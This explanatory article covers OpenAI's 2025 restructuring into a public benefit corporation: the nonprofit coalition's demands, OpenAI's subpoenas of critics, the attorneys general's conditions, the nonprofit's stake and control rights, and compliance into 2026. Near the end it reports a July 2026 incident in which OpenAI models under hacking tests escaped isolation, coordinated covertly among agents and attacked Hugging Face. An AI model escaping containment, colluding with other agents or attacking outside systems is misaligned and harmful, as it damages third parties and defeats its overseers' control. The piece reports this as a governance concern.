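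On 15 May, the day the coalition published its reply, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta to answer the petition from the California nonprofits. They also resolved one of the uncertainties in the coalition's letter by saying that the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, obtained the lawyers' 13-page letter and described it in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

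This met one of the coalition's requests and ruled out the weakest version of "control". OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". They also acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, which the LLC's agreement had not required. The nonprofit would have "access" to the PBC's technology, which Lovely took to mean a license rather than ownership. That reading fits the coalition's expectation that AGI would belong to the PBC.

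Whitmer told Lovely he was glad about the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had over the LLC. Hedley told Frazier that the revised plan had "little impact" on the concerns in the April letter. OpenAI had still not promised mission primacy, a nonprofit veto over releases or an outside enforcer. These were the main points left for the attorneys general to negotiate.

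OpenAI's lawyers also questioned the critics' motives. They mentioned Musk nearly 20 times and wrote that arguments against the restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". The coalition told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had received no money from Musk or any other competitor.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI later used its legal battle with Musk to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits have said they received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 report by The Verge. They include LASST, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology.

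The best-known case is Calvin's. In August a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans. According to The Decoder, these included messages to lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had supported the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

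Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode had backed Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* cited a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI's leaders seemed to suspect Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of being behind the criticism.

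Kwon's explanation gives a plausible reason for OpenAI to ask Encode about money from Musk. Encode had filed its brief with LASST's help, and OpenAI did not have to accept a public denial as proof. But the explanation does not cover why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's funding, but that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

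Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company's approach and said that doing so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He warned that OpenAI must not become a power that people fear, and wrote that the bar for its duty to humanity was "remarkably high".

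## The October 2025 agreements, LASST's assessment and the record since

When Calvin publicly described his subpoena in October 2025, OpenAI had nearly finished negotiating with the attorneys general. On 27 October it signed the California Attorney General's memorandum of understanding (2025), and the next day Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection. The two documents overlap almost completely and, by the coalition's count, contain 20 concessions. Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that OpenAI honored the concessions. OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 28 October.

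### What OpenAI accepted

The concession that mattered most to the coalition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The memorandum expressly rules out considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In May, Whitmer had expected that some balancing would remain under any clause that put the mission first, but this clause allows none on those issues. It is in the certificate of incorporation, as the coalition wanted. The memorandum links it to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change the usual rule that the board manages the company.

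On everything else, the directors still balance profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to decisions such as lobbying. The memorandum also does not fully define "safety and security". The phrase includes all official decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, and Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee can arguably decide what falls within its remit.

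That committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In November 2025, the other three members sat on both boards.

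In Whitmer's example of an unsafe model about to go on sale, this restores much of what the LLC had offered, because the nonprofit itself can again stop the release. It is less clear how far the power extends beyond releases, because OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

The nonprofit also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or weaken the Class N rights. Under the memorandum, however, the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N stock, and these rights with it.

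The attorneys general mainly gained information and time. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights. The notice period gives the attorneys general enough time to prepare a lawsuit, but not the power to veto the change.

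Set against the coalition's requests of April and May, the result was mixed:

| What the coalition asked for | What the agreements provided |
|---|---|
| The mission ahead of profit in all decisions | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit powers at least as strong as in the LLC | An approval right on safety and the power to choose directors, but no general management |
| Protection of those powers from amendment | Yes, unless the nonprofit itself consents |
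| The Charter, with its stop-and-assist commitment, in the certificate | The PBC must publish the Charter as its principles, but the certificate omits it |
| Staff and a budget for the nonprofit's board | The PBC must supply reasonable resources free, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable |
| A majority of directors with no personal interest in the business | A majority of independent directors, with the PBC's board judging who is independent |
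| Profit caps and nonprofit ownership of AGI | Neither |

The coalition had also wanted the nonprofit to be able to dismiss the PBC's executives. Instead, OpenAI made it harder to dismiss Altman, according to trial evidence described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, found that the PBC's bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss Altman. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

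### The stake, the warrant and the votes

The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion. In January 2025 the rumored figure for its stake was $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation ($157 billion) or 9% of the valuation it was then seeking ($340 billion). The nonprofit's share rose along with OpenAI's valuation, though Obsolete attributed the larger sum entirely to the valuation. At $500 billion, a share of 9 to 19% would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion, so the larger share added at least $34 billion.

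It is harder to compare the 26% stake with what the nonprofit gave up, which was reportedly about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps. The new stake is clearly better if OpenAI does moderately well, but the old arrangement would have been worth far more if OpenAI does extremely well. Obsolete applied the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's value to OpenAI and arrived at a company value of $30.9 trillion, most of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars in his post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

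Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser to check the terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. But OpenAI has not disclosed the final terms of the profit caps, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

They also cannot price the warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says it has a 15-year term and would provide "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, but does not give the number of shares. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. Whitmer thought the warrant might come close to replacing the caps or might be "a total fig leaf". The coalition also worried that a reward for rapid growth could make the nonprofit less willing to delay a model. Any large shareholding creates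 some of that temptation, but the warrant strengthens it by setting a target and a deadline.

The size of the stake also affects control. The nonprofit has the exclusive power to appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. According to the coalition's reading of the certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* and Obsolete, by contrast, both credited the nonprofit with the sole power to remove directors.

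If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the required 66.7% amounts to about 90% of the 74% held by other shareholders. Microsoft, with 27%, could block the removal by voting with the nonprofit. If Microsoft voted for removal, about 84% of the remaining votes would also have to be in favor.

This assumes that the nonprofit's share of the votes equals its share of the equity, which is not certain. Whitmer described the vote as one of common shares, but the certificate authorizes about 5.5 billion preferred shares as well as 17.9 billion common ones, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The nonprofit's protection also shrinks as OpenAI issues shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 could have reduced the nonprofit's stake to 22.3%, while raising its value to about $190 billion. With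 a 22.3% stake, removal would take about 86% of the other votes. That percentage would fall further if the nonprofit sold shares to fund its philanthropy, for which it has announced an initial $25 billion.

### The November verdict and its critics

The coalition's November 2025 statement, signed by Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but also "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The signatories thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. The attorneys general had narrower authority, but they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

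The signatories called the loss of AGI "poignant". Microsoft had previously had no rights to AGI, but the October 2025 terms let it use OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032. The terms also required an independent panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Whitmer said on 80,000 Hours that Microsoft could commercialize AGI independently. He found it hard to see how the nonprofit could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it does not control. The nonprofit has lost less if AGI spreads gradually through the economy like other software than if it suddenly gives its owner enormous power.

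Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the PBC's board. Overlapping boards are common in corporate groups, and Whitmer saw one advantage, since directors who took their nonprofit duties seriously would meet less resistance from the PBC. But if most of them were mainly loyal to the PBC, they would be using the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors on themselves. Whitmer would have preferred the boards to share only about two directors.

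A listener to 80,000 Hours argued that the nonprofit's old control had been "illusory in practice" because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener thought a smaller set of powers that everyone had deliberately agreed to might do more good. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction" and accepted that the deal might be better than the situation just before December 2024, but he objected to treating years of neglect as the baseline. Speaking for himself, he said making OpenAI follow its original purpose would have been better for the world.

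Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also thought the nonprofit had not really controlled OpenAI before the restructuring, but drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Its co-president Robert Weissman said in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'* that the nonprofit "serves at the beck and call" of the business and that the deal would entrench this. Weissman's objection is strongest on the overlapping boards, which the agreements barely changed. It is weaker on the committee, which can stop a release without the PBC's consent and whose chair has no seat on the PBC's board.

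### Whether outside pressure mattered

The attorneys general clearly influenced OpenAI. Jennings's office says OpenAI dropped the December plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. It is much harder to tell how much LASST and its allies influenced the attorneys general.

Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before LASST filed anything, so the coalition did not cause it. Whitmer said the coalition helped busy officials, who could demand documents from OpenAI but knew less about AI. He also believed that public support encouraged them to stand up to a very rich opponent. As a small sign of influence, he mentioned the word "primacy", which the coalition had used for the mission's priority over profit. The word appears in Jennings's announcement but not in California's memorandum, and a lawyer could easily have chosen it independently.

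The content of the agreements is better evidence. The coalition had asked for a mission-first clause in the certificate, a nonprofit able to fire directors, and protection against later amendments, and OpenAI accepted a version of each. But at least two of these have other explanations. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, two months before the coalition's first letter, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. And Obsolete reported that the attorneys general wrote angrily to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about deaths linked to ChatGPT. Those deaths gave the attorneys general their own reason to concentrate on safety.

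LASST was only one of several critics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) listed Musk, former employees and nonprofit leaders among the plan's opponents. OpenAI executives, meanwhile, had raised the possibility of leaving California, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Obsolete. Altman said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave. Advocacy probably did more to shape the conditions than to start the review. Whitmer doubted that anyone would ever know how much difference the advocacy made.

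### The record in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff had dismissed the agreements as "a hastily arranged deal". Delaware's review, however, had lasted more than a year. Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and the testimony gave outsiders a rare view of how the nonprofit operated.

Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. He had an interest in showing that his committee worked, but he was under oath, and his account is the best public evidence that its power is real. He did not make clear when the delays occurred. If some came before October 2025, they are also evidence against the claim that the old control was only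 nominal.

In November 2025 the coalition had named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. LASST and Encode returned to them in a September 2026 report:

- **Dual board roles.** Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had not explained how they kept their duties apart. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, which partly explains the answer, but it leaves out the nonprofit's most important power.
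- **A new independent director.** OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026, but to both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. It had until late October to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Moving an existing director off the PBC's board would satisfy the memorandum, so compliance need not bring in any new expertise.
- **A nonprofit chief executive.** The nonprofit had none by September. It had announced its first full-time hires in March.
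- **Committee staff.** LASST and Encode found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the committee, although the PBC must provide reasonable help free of charge.
- **Public reporting.** The PBC had not yet published its first annual report on the mission, which was due soon. The terms of the warrant and the full powers of the committee also remained secret.

The shortage of staff became more worrying in July 2026. OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed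 testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

None of this involved releasing a model, which is when the committee's power is clearest. The committee also has authority over development, but part-time directors can hardly supervise internal tests unless someone tells them what is happening. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had warned the committee earlier.

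Not For Private Gain treated the attack as a reason to mark the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant". The label is cautious, but the evidence for it is thin. The rule governs what directors may consider, and a bad decision by employees does not show that a director put revenue ahead of safety. Only board or committee records could show that. The evidence is thin throughout the report's assessment. LASST and Encode rated five of the 20 commitments they checked as met and eight as presumably met, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach.

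They criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, more strongly. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The framework also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities when OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking skills. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and said it would update the framework.

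The 2025 memorandum does not stop California from suing OpenAI over an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

Shareholders may also become more important in enforcement. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. To sue, shareholders need a stake worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and a listing would lower that to $2 million. Whitmer expected the mission-only clause to make a suit over safety easier to win. In July, Fortune (2026) published a call for the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. LASST and Encode asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive the offering.
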